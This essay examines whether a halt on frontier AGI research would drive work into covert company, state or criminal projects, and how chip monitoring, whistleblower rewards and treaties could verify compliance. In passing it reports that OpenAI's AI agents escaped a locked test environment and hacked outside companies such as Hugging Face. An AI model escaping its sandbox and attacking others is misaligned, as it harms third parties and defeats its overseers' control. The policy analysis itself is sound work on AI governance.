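# Whether a halt on public AGI research would drive it out of sight, and what verification could do about it

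## What a halt would stop and what it means to move out of sight

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would perform at human level across all cognitive domains. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies are trying to build it. Some researchers, politicians and members of the public want them to stop, at least for a while, because they fear people could lose control of such systems or use them for cyber and biological attacks. A common objection is that a halt would end only the public work, and that the rest would continue in unannounced company projects, in military programmes, or in countries that never agreed to stop.

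A halt is any stop to the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It can be a pause of a few months or an open-ended ban, and it can come from a company's own decision, a law or a treaty. These kinds of halt differ considerably in how much development they can cover, and so in how much they leave for others to continue.

### How developers make a frontier model

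Training creates a model. Chips pass huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjust its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running a finished model, which happens every time someone asks ChatGPT a question. Most proposals for a halt concern training. Rodriguez (2026) explained on a podcast from the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours that governments could tomorrow stop companies from building anything more powerful, and people could go on using today's models as they do now.

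That separation holds only while the existing models are safe to run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that rules on training come too late once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe when run. It would therefore halt development before anyone builds an AGI able to automate AI research, because such a system might lead within months or a few years to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

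Progress in AI has three inputs: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the processing power developers use, nearly all of it from specialised chips in large data centres. Algorithms are the methods for designing and training a model, and better ones get more capability from the same compute. Data is whatever the model learns from, which increasingly includes the output of other models. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. A single invention can save more than that. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving. If a halt limited only chips, capability could still rise through better algorithms and data.

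### Measuring a training run

Regulators measure a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and add them up over the whole run. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act the European Commission (2025) gives developers this formula:

C = N × H × U × L

C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, U is the utilisation (the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice), and L is the length of the run in seconds.

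Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. At that rate, they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days.

The example uses the limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The draft would let anyone own up to 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) without monitoring, require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and ban runs above 10^24. Those 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 20 years to reach 4 × 10^24, the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Two thousand H100s would reach 4 × 10^24 in two months, which is why so much of the debate is about large data centers. But better algorithms cut the compute needed for training threefold each year. Three years of these savings would shorten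 the 20-year run to about nine months, provided that the research behind them continued.

The total depends partly on what the rules count. The Commission counts the compute a developer uses to generate private training data with another model, including samples it discards, so some inference counts as training. Developers need not count exploratory experiments that serve only to inform their researchers. A laboratory could run months of such experiments, find a much more efficient way to train, and add nothing to the figure it reports for its next model.

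### The calls for a halt since 2023

The best-known early call was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the request covered neither AI research in general nor products already on the market. The pause did not happen, according to MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023).

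Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that the organisers of a debate among people who thought AI might destroy the world could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause. Most thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would also keep improving during a pause, so developers might make one large jump when it ended.

Late in 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement that went further by asking for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. A week later, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government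 to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing down automated AI research. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. They said that no company or country dares to slow down alone and that the means of slowing down together do not exist. The statement had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026), including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for the slowdown. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers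 spent it on safety. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within days.

President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and said that limits on AI would please only China, according to AP's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, as saying that under a moratorium "China will overlap us." At the end of September the president and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

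Amodei's "pacing" is weaker than a halt. He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is one form of the worry about displacement, in which halted research continues in another place, by other people or in a less visible form. A slowdown raises the same worry, since anyone outside the arrangement can keep going at the old speed.

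### What each kind of halt can reach

A company that pauses on its own controls only its own staff, chips and unreleased models. The main advantage of such a pause is speed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own model training after the July attack. In September, David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, told the laboratory heads to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The disadvantage is that rivals gain ground. Rodriguez estimates that they gain about a month for every month of pause today, and would gain more once AI does most of the research, because their automated researchers would keep improving during the pause.

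Companies could pause together, but that may be illegal. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. However many companies pause, outsiders can't verify it unless someone independent has access inside each company. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

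A country's law binds every developer on its territory, including those who would never halt voluntarily. It can also affect developers abroad. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Chambers' *Navigating the EU's AI Act* explains. A government can refuse to export chips to countries that continue the research. But market rules don't constrain a developer who keeps a model for internal use or sells it elsewhere, and export bans don't affect chips that have already left the country.

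The wording of a law also affects what a halt would stop. Guggenheim (July 2026) reported in *AI's Economic Reckoning* that the push for a moratorium on data centres was "going mainstream" among House Democrats. A ban on new buildings would still let developers train new models on all existing chips.

Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Other developers may be equally close. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which has backing from the United Arab Emirates, told NPR while arguing against a freeze that the institute's model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both figures are rough estimates of the time needed to reach the present frontier, which may be a long way from AGI.

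An international agreement can bind governments, so it is the natural way to restrain their military programmes. Participants in the 2023 debate roughly agreed that, under a successful agreement, member states would ban the training of frontier models, enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips, and keep such chips from countries that stayed out. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has proposed a negotiated freeze between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues think that a deal between those two without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

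Such an agreement also depends on verification, the methods one party uses to gain justified confidence that another is keeping to the rules. Amodei says any deal with China would need either "ironclad verifiability" or limits so modest that cheating would not threaten a country's military survival.

### Where the halted work could go

A laboratory that relocates to a country without restrictions may remain visible, because it can go on publishing papers and selling products. Visibility also depends on the observer, since the officials who fund a classified programme can see it and a foreign inspector cannot. For the purposes of a halt, a project is covert if its sponsor hides it from the people who are supposed to monitor the halt. Halted work could go to five main places, and it would leave quite different traces in each.

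The smallest move out of sight is to unannounced work inside the same company. Managers stop the releases and public statements, and the researchers carry on. The verifier may know exactly where the data centre is and how many chips it holds, but not what the chips are doing, since a company has legitimate reasons to keep them busy serving existing models to customers.

Military and classified programmes have a state's money, secure sites and legal secrecy, and that state may itself have signed the agreement. Scher and colleagues list covert state-backed projects within member countries as one of the two main threats to their own treaty. They believe that large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but that governments may build them as they come to see what superintelligence would mean for their security. Verifiers would then need to find undeclared compute, meaning chips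 whose existence and location nobody has reported.

American politicians most often mention other countries as the place research would go, and Scher and colleagues list this as the other main threat. Existing foreign developers can carry on, which involves no move, or researchers and money can leave the country that halts and join them. A treaty prevents either only as far as its membership and chip controls extend.

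Small or scattered groups might be former employees, start-ups or hobbyists, each with too few chips to reach any threshold. Sixteen H100s fit in a small room. By the arithmetic above, one such group could not train anything like a frontier model from scratch in a reasonable time. The concern is therefore that many groups could pool their chips, or that algorithms could improve until a few chips are enough.

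Research that needs few chips could go on in any of the other four places. It includes theory, small experiments and the search for training methods that need less computing power. A monitor who watches only electricity use and chip sales would miss it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to contribute, and they propose to check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering.

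## The argument that a halt drives research into hiding

People made this argument long before today's AI companies existed. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed in Wired magazine that scientists stop pursuing technologies that might one day copy themselves out of control, which he called relinquishment. He meant genetics, nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of atoms) and robotics, including robots more intelligent than people. He thought verification would be difficult but possible, if it happened on an unprecedented scale and scientists were willing to blow the whistle.

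The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that abandoning whole fields would push them underground, where "development would continue unimpeded by ethics or regulation". He thought terrorists and other irresponsible people would then have a monopoly on dangerous expertise. He shared Joy's worries about the technologies, but thought competition made it "economic suicide" for a company or country to give up technological progress. He also argued that nanotechnology had no central project to stop, only many projects with different aims.

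Kurzweil did support narrower bans, such as a guideline against building machines able to reproduce in the natural environment. So he and Joy disagreed mainly about how much to give up, and the same question comes up with AGI. A limit on the largest training runs would affect a handful of companies, while a ban on research into better algorithms would affect thousands of people in universities and start-ups and looks much more like the broad relinquishment Kurzweil expected to fail.

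John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, applied the argument to AI in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He compared AI with nuclear weapons, which international institutions had already been unable to control in Iran and North Korea. There are few ways to build a nuclear bomb, and all of them require large facilities that hardly anyone but a state can afford. But AI research, he wrote, "can be done in a garage", and there were probably many routes to human-level AI. He therefore called a verified global treaty a "nonstarter".

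Joy had also suggested that scientists take an oath against dangerous AI research. McGinnis thought many would refuse because they didn't share Joy's forecast, and that governments would not let their scientists keep an oath that weakened national defence. Industry would pay people well to break it. Even a willing scientist would have trouble complying, because nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will matter.

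McGinnis limited his garage comparison to the technology of 2010, and it no longer applies to frontier models, because the few chips that fit in a garage would take decades to train one. His point about unpredictable discoveries has held up better, since a small experiment can still lead to a method that makes every large training run cheaper.

### Belrose and Bostrom on pausing AI

The AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) wrote *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* for an online debate six months after the open letter that asked for a pause. She distinguished the pause that advocates would design from the one that governments would probably adopt. The ideal version is a treaty among all governments that could build powerful AI. She thought this highly unlikely, because each country could gain a great deal by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing development in secret. She therefore assumed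 that the United States and many of its allies would pause, while AI elsewhere kept improving at a "steady but somewhat reduced pace".

Belrose expected illegal laboratories to appear in countries that paused and to train their models remotely on hardware in countries that had not. The researchers who cared least about safety would join foreign laboratories, perhaps without leaving home. Foreign governments would encourage investment in AI to get ahead while they could. Law-abiding companies would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, for example by building models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently.

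Of these, only the illegal laboratories would be covert. The foreign ones would operate legally and in public, and a regulator could see what the loophole-seekers were doing without having the power to stop them. Better detection would therefore address only part of what worried her.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), examines when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, so he counts delay as a serious harm. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

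Bostrom lists ways that a pause could do harm. Work could go underground, or shift to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could move AI from civilian to military control. Countries could sign a treaty and cheat. He calls the ways a pause could backfire "many and quite plausible", but gives no probabilities for them. He also says that his analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy.

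Between them, these writers claim that people would still want to build advanced AI after a halt, that a halt constrains only the work its enforcers can see, that developers can move or hide what they need, and that hidden work would be less safe.

### Whether people would still want to build it

A ban doesn't make AGI less valuable to whoever builds it. Belrose says AGI is almost by definition the most useful invention ever, and expects its military value to dwarf that of chemical weapons. She therefore considers the chemical weapons ban a poor precedent and expects something closer to the race for the nuclear bomb. A halt could even make continuing more attractive, because a developer who ignores it has fewer competitors.

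*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 post that reports an online conversation with antra, a contributor at Anima Labs, gives two further reasons. First, an AI can work for its owner in secret, whereas a country gets little use from a nuclear weapon that nobody knows about. Second, according to antra, research on capabilities takes less compute and money than most people assume, but few people outside the leading laboratories try to build frontier models because they expect those laboratories to get there first. If a halt stopped the laboratories, it would remove that reason to stay out.

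*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes an argument by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that others would keep racing. The institute pointed to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement is good evidence that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence while its government allows it, but we can infer little from it about what Alibaba would do if Beijing had agreed to a halt.

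*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium, because a government that expects to lose control of a superintelligence gains nothing by building one first. Belrose had already considered this argument and replied that advocates would have to persuade every government that the problem is as hard as the pessimists believe, possibly within a few years. The incentive therefore depends a good deal on how dangerous governments think AGI is, and a government that remains unconvinced has the most to gain when the others stop.

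### What enforcers can see

Antra says that national security officials see treaties as a way to limit covert activity and make it inconvenient, but not to end it. Such treaties are still worth having for most weapons. Antra thinks AI is the exception because a hidden system is so useful to its owner, and doubts that anyone could regulate the training of new AIs for more than three or four years before somebody defected.

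These are opinions from an informal conversation. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* includes no calculation to support the figure of three or four years and no estimate of the amount of untracked compute, which antra calls "huge" and expects to scatter onto grey and black markets as soon as regulation looks likely.

Detection also depends on what enforcers are looking for. McGinnis was thinking of researchers with ideas and ordinary computers, and it's hard to imagine inspectors keeping track of all of them. A building with tens of thousands of chips is easier to find, because it needs a lot of electricity and a way to get rid of the heat. A limit on giant training runs may therefore be enforceable even if a ban on AI research is not.

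### Moving people, chips and knowledge

Knowledge is the easiest of these to move. Researchers have published many of the field's methods, anyone can copy a file, and people would still know how a transformer works after a ban. Researchers can also emigrate or, as Belrose points out, work remotely for a foreign employer.

Chips are harder to move, but a developer does not always need to move them. The illegal laboratories that Belrose imagines would rent computing power abroad and keep only their staff at home. This works only while some country with enough chips stays outside the halt and rents them to foreigners with little scrutiny.

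She also expects enforcement to get harder with time. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power per dollar of graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI, doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the same money buys 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. A cluster that now fills a conspicuous building might eventually fit in an ordinary one. Belrose noted in 2023 that most proposals for a pause left hardware research alone. Some later proposals go further. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor chips, but old chips would remain, and a small clandestine industry could in principle improve on them.

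Training a new frontier model requires skilled people, chips and knowledge. If any one of these is hard to get, easy access to the others does not help much. The argument is therefore weaker for frontier training than for research in general, at least as long as frontier training takes thousands of chips.

### Whether hidden work would be less safe

Belrose writes that illegal laboratories would "presumably" put much less emphasis on safety than legal ones. A plausible reason is that cautious developers would obey a halt and reckless ones would not, so the average developer still at work would be more reckless than before. Secrecy would make things worse, because outside researchers could not examine a hidden model, and its developers could not easily ask for help or warn others about a fault they had found.

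She also thinks that legal safety research would suffer. Alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, advances by trying methods on real models and correcting what goes wrong. A pause in 2023 would have limited researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose compares this with the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, when people concerned about alignment had little to work on except theory and toy experiments and, in her view, made hardly any progress. So a hidden project could build more capable systems while the people best placed to make them safe were still studying old ones.

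There is little evidence that secret projects would be less careful than public laboratories, which should be judged by how they actually operate. OpenAI publishes safety research, but its agents still hacked Hugging Face. Some secret projects might be more careful. A government running one has its own reasons not to lose control of it, and perhaps less commercial pressure to release a model early. But the public learned about the attack because OpenAI disclosed it, and a secret project would have had strong reasons to keep it quiet.

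### When only the cautious stop

In the unilateral version of the argument, a country or company that stops on its own gives its lead to those who care least about the reasons for stopping, even if no one hides their research. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply to the advocates of relinquishment, argues similarly that ethical guidelines can reduce the dangers among people willing to follow them, but that less cautious or less benevolent developers will refuse.

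McGinnis thought that if the United States gave up AI, rogue nations would have a greater incentive to develop it. He also believed the United States was best able to keep the peace, so the whole world would lose if the country fell behind. Readers who trust the U.S. government less will expect a smaller loss, although few would prefer the governments he had in mind.

Belrose adds that as other countries catch up, the pausing countries would come under pressure to lift their restrictions all at once. Better chips would already be available, so AI capabilities would jump, leaving little time to find and correct mistakes. She thinks nearly all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from such jumps. She also fears that a pausing country might be tempted to attack a rival before the rival's research got too far.

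Bostrom is less worried about a leader who stops briefly. A developer that is ahead can use some of its lead to take extra precautions, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. This kind of pause also requires no regulator and is unlikely to become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive, but says it is unclear who is ahead and that the lead is only a few months. The argument against a unilateral pause is therefore much stronger when the pause lasts several years than when it ends before anyone overtakes the leader.

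### When the halt covers only civilian work

Governments may halt companies' AGI research and exempt their own. McGinnis thought computing was so important to defence that no state would voluntarily give it up or let its scientists do so. Lawmakers could write a national security exemption into the halt, or officials could choose not to enforce it against classified programmes.

The most capable models now come from companies. If those companies stopped, a military programme could become the most advanced in the world without speeding up, and it could hire the researchers who had lost their jobs. Any later agreement would then have to cover secret weapons research, which governments are especially reluctant to let foreigners inspect.

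Bostrom expects such a shift to increase the emphasis on destructive uses, reduce democratic oversight and perhaps make alignment work less competent. He also mentions the risk that a few people could use military AI to seize power. Citizens might not know about the work, even if their own leaders had ordered it.

Bostrom thinks an international ban on all new frontier systems might avoid this if it included effective verification, but that it would carry other dangers. The ban could become permanent, since development could not continue anywhere, and the machinery for enforcing it could lead towards global totalitarianism. If enforcement were weak, AI development would continue only in the least cooperative states and in signatories' covert programmes.

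### Three meanings of "merely"

Someone who says a halt would merely drive research out of sight may mean that some research would go into hiding, that enough would go into hiding to make the halt futile, or that the halt would leave the world in more danger than before. Each claim depends on different assumptions.

| | Some research moves | The halt is futile | The halt makes things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
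| Incentive to continue | A few people keep it | Nearly everyone able to build AGI keeps it | Some reckless but capable developers keep it |
| Limits of detection | Enforcers miss some projects | Enforcers miss even very large projects, or cannot reach them | Enforcers miss, or cannot reach, a project able to build dangerous AI |
| Moving or hiding what is needed | Possible for some work | Possible at the scale of today's frontier | Possible at whatever scale is dangerous |
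| Less safety in hidden work | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, unless the halt does harm in some other way |

A halt would almost certainly drive some research into hiding. That alone is a weak objection to it, because every tax has some evaders and governments still collect most of what they are owed.

McGinnis comes closest to saying that a halt is futile, since he called legal prohibitions "certain to be ineffective" under the technology and politics of his day. Whether a halt is futile depends on how much research continues in hiding. If hidden projects turn out to be much smaller and slower than the public ones they replace, a halt is not futile, however careless those projects are.

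Kurzweil and Belrose argue that a halt would make things worse. Belrose's argument allows for a halt that partly works, and she expected progress abroad to slow a little. She claims that the remaining work would be more dangerous and that the time gained would do little good.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much more dangerous it would have to be. Let p be the chance that someone builds AGI in a given period, and r the chance of a catastrophe if they do. Leaving other harms aside, a halt raises the risk only if

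p(halt) × r(halt) > p(no halt) × r(no halt)

Suppose a halt cuts the chance that anyone builds AGI within ten years from 60% to 30%, and that AGI from a public laboratory has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Without the halt, the overall risk is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. The halt raises the risk only if AGI from a hidden project has more than a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is possible, because 0.3 × 0.4 is also 12%. But if AGI from a public laboratory has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 36% without a halt and at most 30% with one, even if AGI from a hidden project is certain to cause a catastrophe.

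The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores what happens after the ten years, including the sudden jump that Belrose fears. But it suggests why people disagree so stubbornly about a halt. The safer someone thinks public AI development is, the more easily displacement can outweigh the benefits of a halt. Belrose, who believes that alignment is going fairly well, therefore has much more to fear from driving research into hiding than people who expect public development to end in disaster.

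### Replies to Belrose and Bostrom

One of Belrose's critics replied that her core argument fails if alignment is so hard that current methods have no chance of solving it. The failure of earlier theoretical work is weak evidence against that view, since early attempts at a very hard problem would fail anyway. Belrose answered that anyone who predicts a fundamentally new kind of danger needs some reason to think that developers could not handle it as it arose. Neither side could settle the disagreement with the models available in 2023.

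Others in the debate said she was attacking a kind of pause they did not want, and proposed lasting international limits on larger models instead. David Manheim, for example, suggested a monitoring agency, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, that would approve small systems quickly and review new ones carefully. These proposals answer her predictions about a pause confined to America and its allies, but not her doubt that governments would agree to anything broader, or keep to it if they did.

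One critic responded similarly to Bostrom's list, saying that underground work, military exemptions and cheating are all just ways for a pause to fail, and that a failed pause does not show that racing ahead is any safer. This is a fair answer to the claim that a halt would be futile, because an attempt that achieves nothing may also do little harm. But it does not deal well with the claim that a halt would make things worse, since a half-enforced halt could drive out the careful developers and leave the less careful ones.

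Belrose later added a note to her essay saying she would oppose even a global pause that worked, because she thought the institutions needed to enforce it would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny. The critic of Bostrom's list thought this fear was exaggerated, since governments already control nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons without a totalitarian world state. That comparison is reasonable for large data centres, but it is less reassuring if enforcers also have to monitor small clusters of chips and individual researchers' work. The more research people can hide, the more of that monitoring a halt would need.

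## The argument that hidden research would be smaller and slower

Many supporters of a halt accept that some people would continue the research in secret. They expect these people to be far fewer than today's researchers and to work much more slowly, so they think even a halt that some people evade would delay AGI.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects total effort on frontier research to fall to about 1–10% of its earlier level once the draft treaty is in force. Scher is the lead author of that treaty, which would also make some kinds of AI research illegal. His estimate is informal, and he calls it speculative and sensitive to how credible the enforcement is. The estimate is of effort, not progress, and the two could differ a lot if the researchers who continue are unusually good.

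### What secrecy costs

The leading laboratories pay for their research with sales and with money from investors who expect more sales. A hidden laboratory can't advertise its models, and any customer might report it. Investors would risk prosecution too, so Scher expects them to pull out. Any remaining money would be hard to spend without being noticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that intelligence agencies look for purchases of chips, raw materials and data-centre components, and estimates that they could do this within a year.

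Under the draft treaty, factories could deliver new AI chips only to monitored data centres. A hidden laboratory would have to rely on chips that someone smuggled, concealed before the rules took effect, or kept in clusters too small to declare. In a 2025 paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Preventing covert ASI development in countries within our agreement*, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects this unmonitored stock to shrink as chips break, but knows of no good estimate of how fast.

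*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a rough idea of how a chip shortage affects progress. Time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In the paper's theory, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The evidence includes two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose time horizons rose with training compute as the theory predicts. Two families are a small sample, and the theory describes an industry that is still growing. A hidden laboratory with a fixed or shrinking stock of chips would be well outside those conditions, though the shortage seems unlikely to help it.

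Hidden researchers also lose access to each other's results. Suppose AGI requires ten more discoveries, each building on the one before, and ten laboratories are looking for them. Each laboratory can start from the latest discovery by any of them if they all publish, but has to make all ten itself if they all hide. The loss is smaller for a group that starts with a leading company's secrets, which Scher says are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to protect. Without those secrets, he thinks, the group would have to start from what the open-source community knows, perhaps several months behind the frontier.

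Scher argues that people and companies usually obey prohibitions, partly because they fear punishment, and that banned research would carry a social stigma. The draft treaty leaves penalties to each country, but he considers prison sentences plausible.

Everyone who joins a hidden project could expose it. Scher wants to reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

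Large projects are much harder to hide than small ones because more people could report them. If each member independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a group of 20 has about an 18% chance of exposure that year, and a group of 500 has over a 99% chance. If the members are very loyal and each has a 0.1% chance, a group of 500 still has a 39% chance. These reporting rates are invented, and a careful sponsor would reduce the risk by telling most of the staff very little, but that would also make it harder for them to help each other.

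### A few hundred people

The number of people a verifier would have to watch depends on who counts as a researcher. MIRI's team puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Companies that make the relevant hardware employ around a million people, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes chip design and manufacturing experts in its count of relevant experts but still puts the total at hundreds to thousands, fewer than the draft treaty does.

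The MIRI post includes a guess that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate. The yearly saving in compute would then shrink from threefold to about 1.4-fold, so a threefold saving would take three years. The post describes this as an uncertain gut estimate.

The same guess also weakens the argument, because it implies that a few defectors could have most of the know-how. Under that guess, 500 of the 5,000 people at the top companies would account for two thirds of the progress. Suppose effort fell to 10% of its earlier level, the upper end of Scher's range, and the people who carried on were exactly those 500. If they worked together and had enough chips, algorithmic progress might slow by only a third. So the estimate of 1–10% is reassuring only if the best researchers are about as likely to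 stop as everyone else.

Barnett (2026), however, thinks in *The Closing Window* that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed, because there are so few of them. The MIRI post similarly argues that keeping track of 500 particular people does not look very hard. Barnett warns that regular interviews with researchers would fail if they moved to countries that refuse to cooperate. One or two defectors would also be harder to spot than a few hundred. They could pass on a company's best methods, but someone else would still have to supply the chips and most of the labour.

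This argument assumes that people do the research. When the MIRI post appeared in November 2025, its author did not think AI systems were good enough to drive progress. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the human role was narrowing at every step of AI development, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*. Once AI can do most research, Scher expects a hidden project to need only chips and a copy of a capable model. The project could run as many AI researchers as its chips allowed, without paying salaries or having the threat of prison deter its researchers. But Scher sees one advantage for verifiers, since closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

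The small number of experts therefore helps most if a halt begins early. A halt that begins after AI can do their work would have to rely much more on controlling chips and preventing theft of the models.

### Companies, states and small groups

Scher distinguishes between established AI companies, covert state programmes, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. Secrecy costs them quite different things.

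| | Established company | State programme | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Can't sell the hidden work or raise money for it openly | Can pay from a secret budget and needs no customers | Usually has little, though a criminal group may have a lot |
| Chips | Has many, mostly where inspectors can find them | Can set some aside before signing | Has a few, or must smuggle more |
| Recruitment | Already employs experts, any of whom may talk | Can offer pay, status and protection, but missing experts may attract attention | Must find experts willing to become criminals |
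| Others' results | Knows its own methods but loses its rivals' | Can use spies | Depends mostly on published work |
| Fear of the law | Strong | Weak while the government protects its staff | Weak among criminals and committed believers |

The argument is strongest for companies. Scher describes them as generally law-abiding, and they have a great deal to lose. The treaty would let them keep selling access to existing models, which would give them some money for hidden research but also a legal business to protect.

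The argument is weakest for states. People who do secret research on a government's orders have little reason to fear its police, so the 1–10% estimate is a poor guide to how many people a state could put to work. Barnett points out that states may stockpile chips if they expect a ban. They may also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres and classified research programmes, whether or not they are hiding anything there. Anthropic warned in June that AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo and that the temptation to continue would be enormous, according to The New Indian Express.

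A state still needs chips and experts, and money can't quickly replace either if other countries control the chip factories and know who the experts are. Scher also proposes that leaders publicly declare secret AI work a serious offence, even for people whose superiors ordered it. He cites CIA director James Schlesinger, who in 1973 ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a declaration could help a leader stop an agency acting on its own, but would do much less if the leader had approved the project.

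A critic of the draft treaty asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. Cartels have plenty of money, are already interested in unusual weapons, and are hard to defeat. The critic expected that a ban would leave many chips with no profitable legal use, and that a surprisingly large number of AI researchers would defect to anyone who would employ them.

A member of the team behind the treaty replied that chips would still be valuable for legal uses, because owners could still run today's models on them under monitoring. The team member also argued that governments would crack down on smuggling and recruitment, much as they do with terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and that researchers would face strong peer pressure not to join hidden projects, but conceded that the problem was not trivial.

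Cartels avoid two of the obstacles in the table, since they have money and already break the law, but they still lack chips and experts. A cartel could probably hire a few researchers and hide a small cluster, but it would have much more trouble assembling tens of thousands of chips and powering them for months. Small groups of academics have even fewer resources. Scher expects them to make slow progress, if any, unless they find an entirely new approach to AI. Fear of the law may not deter the most committed academics, but some would reveal themselves by publishing their results.

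### When the frontier stands still

Supporters of monitoring often compare a hidden project with open ones that are still making progress. In their summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent projects. They were discussing Plan A, a proposal by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project for the United States and China to inspect each other's data centres and let AI advance at an agreed speed.

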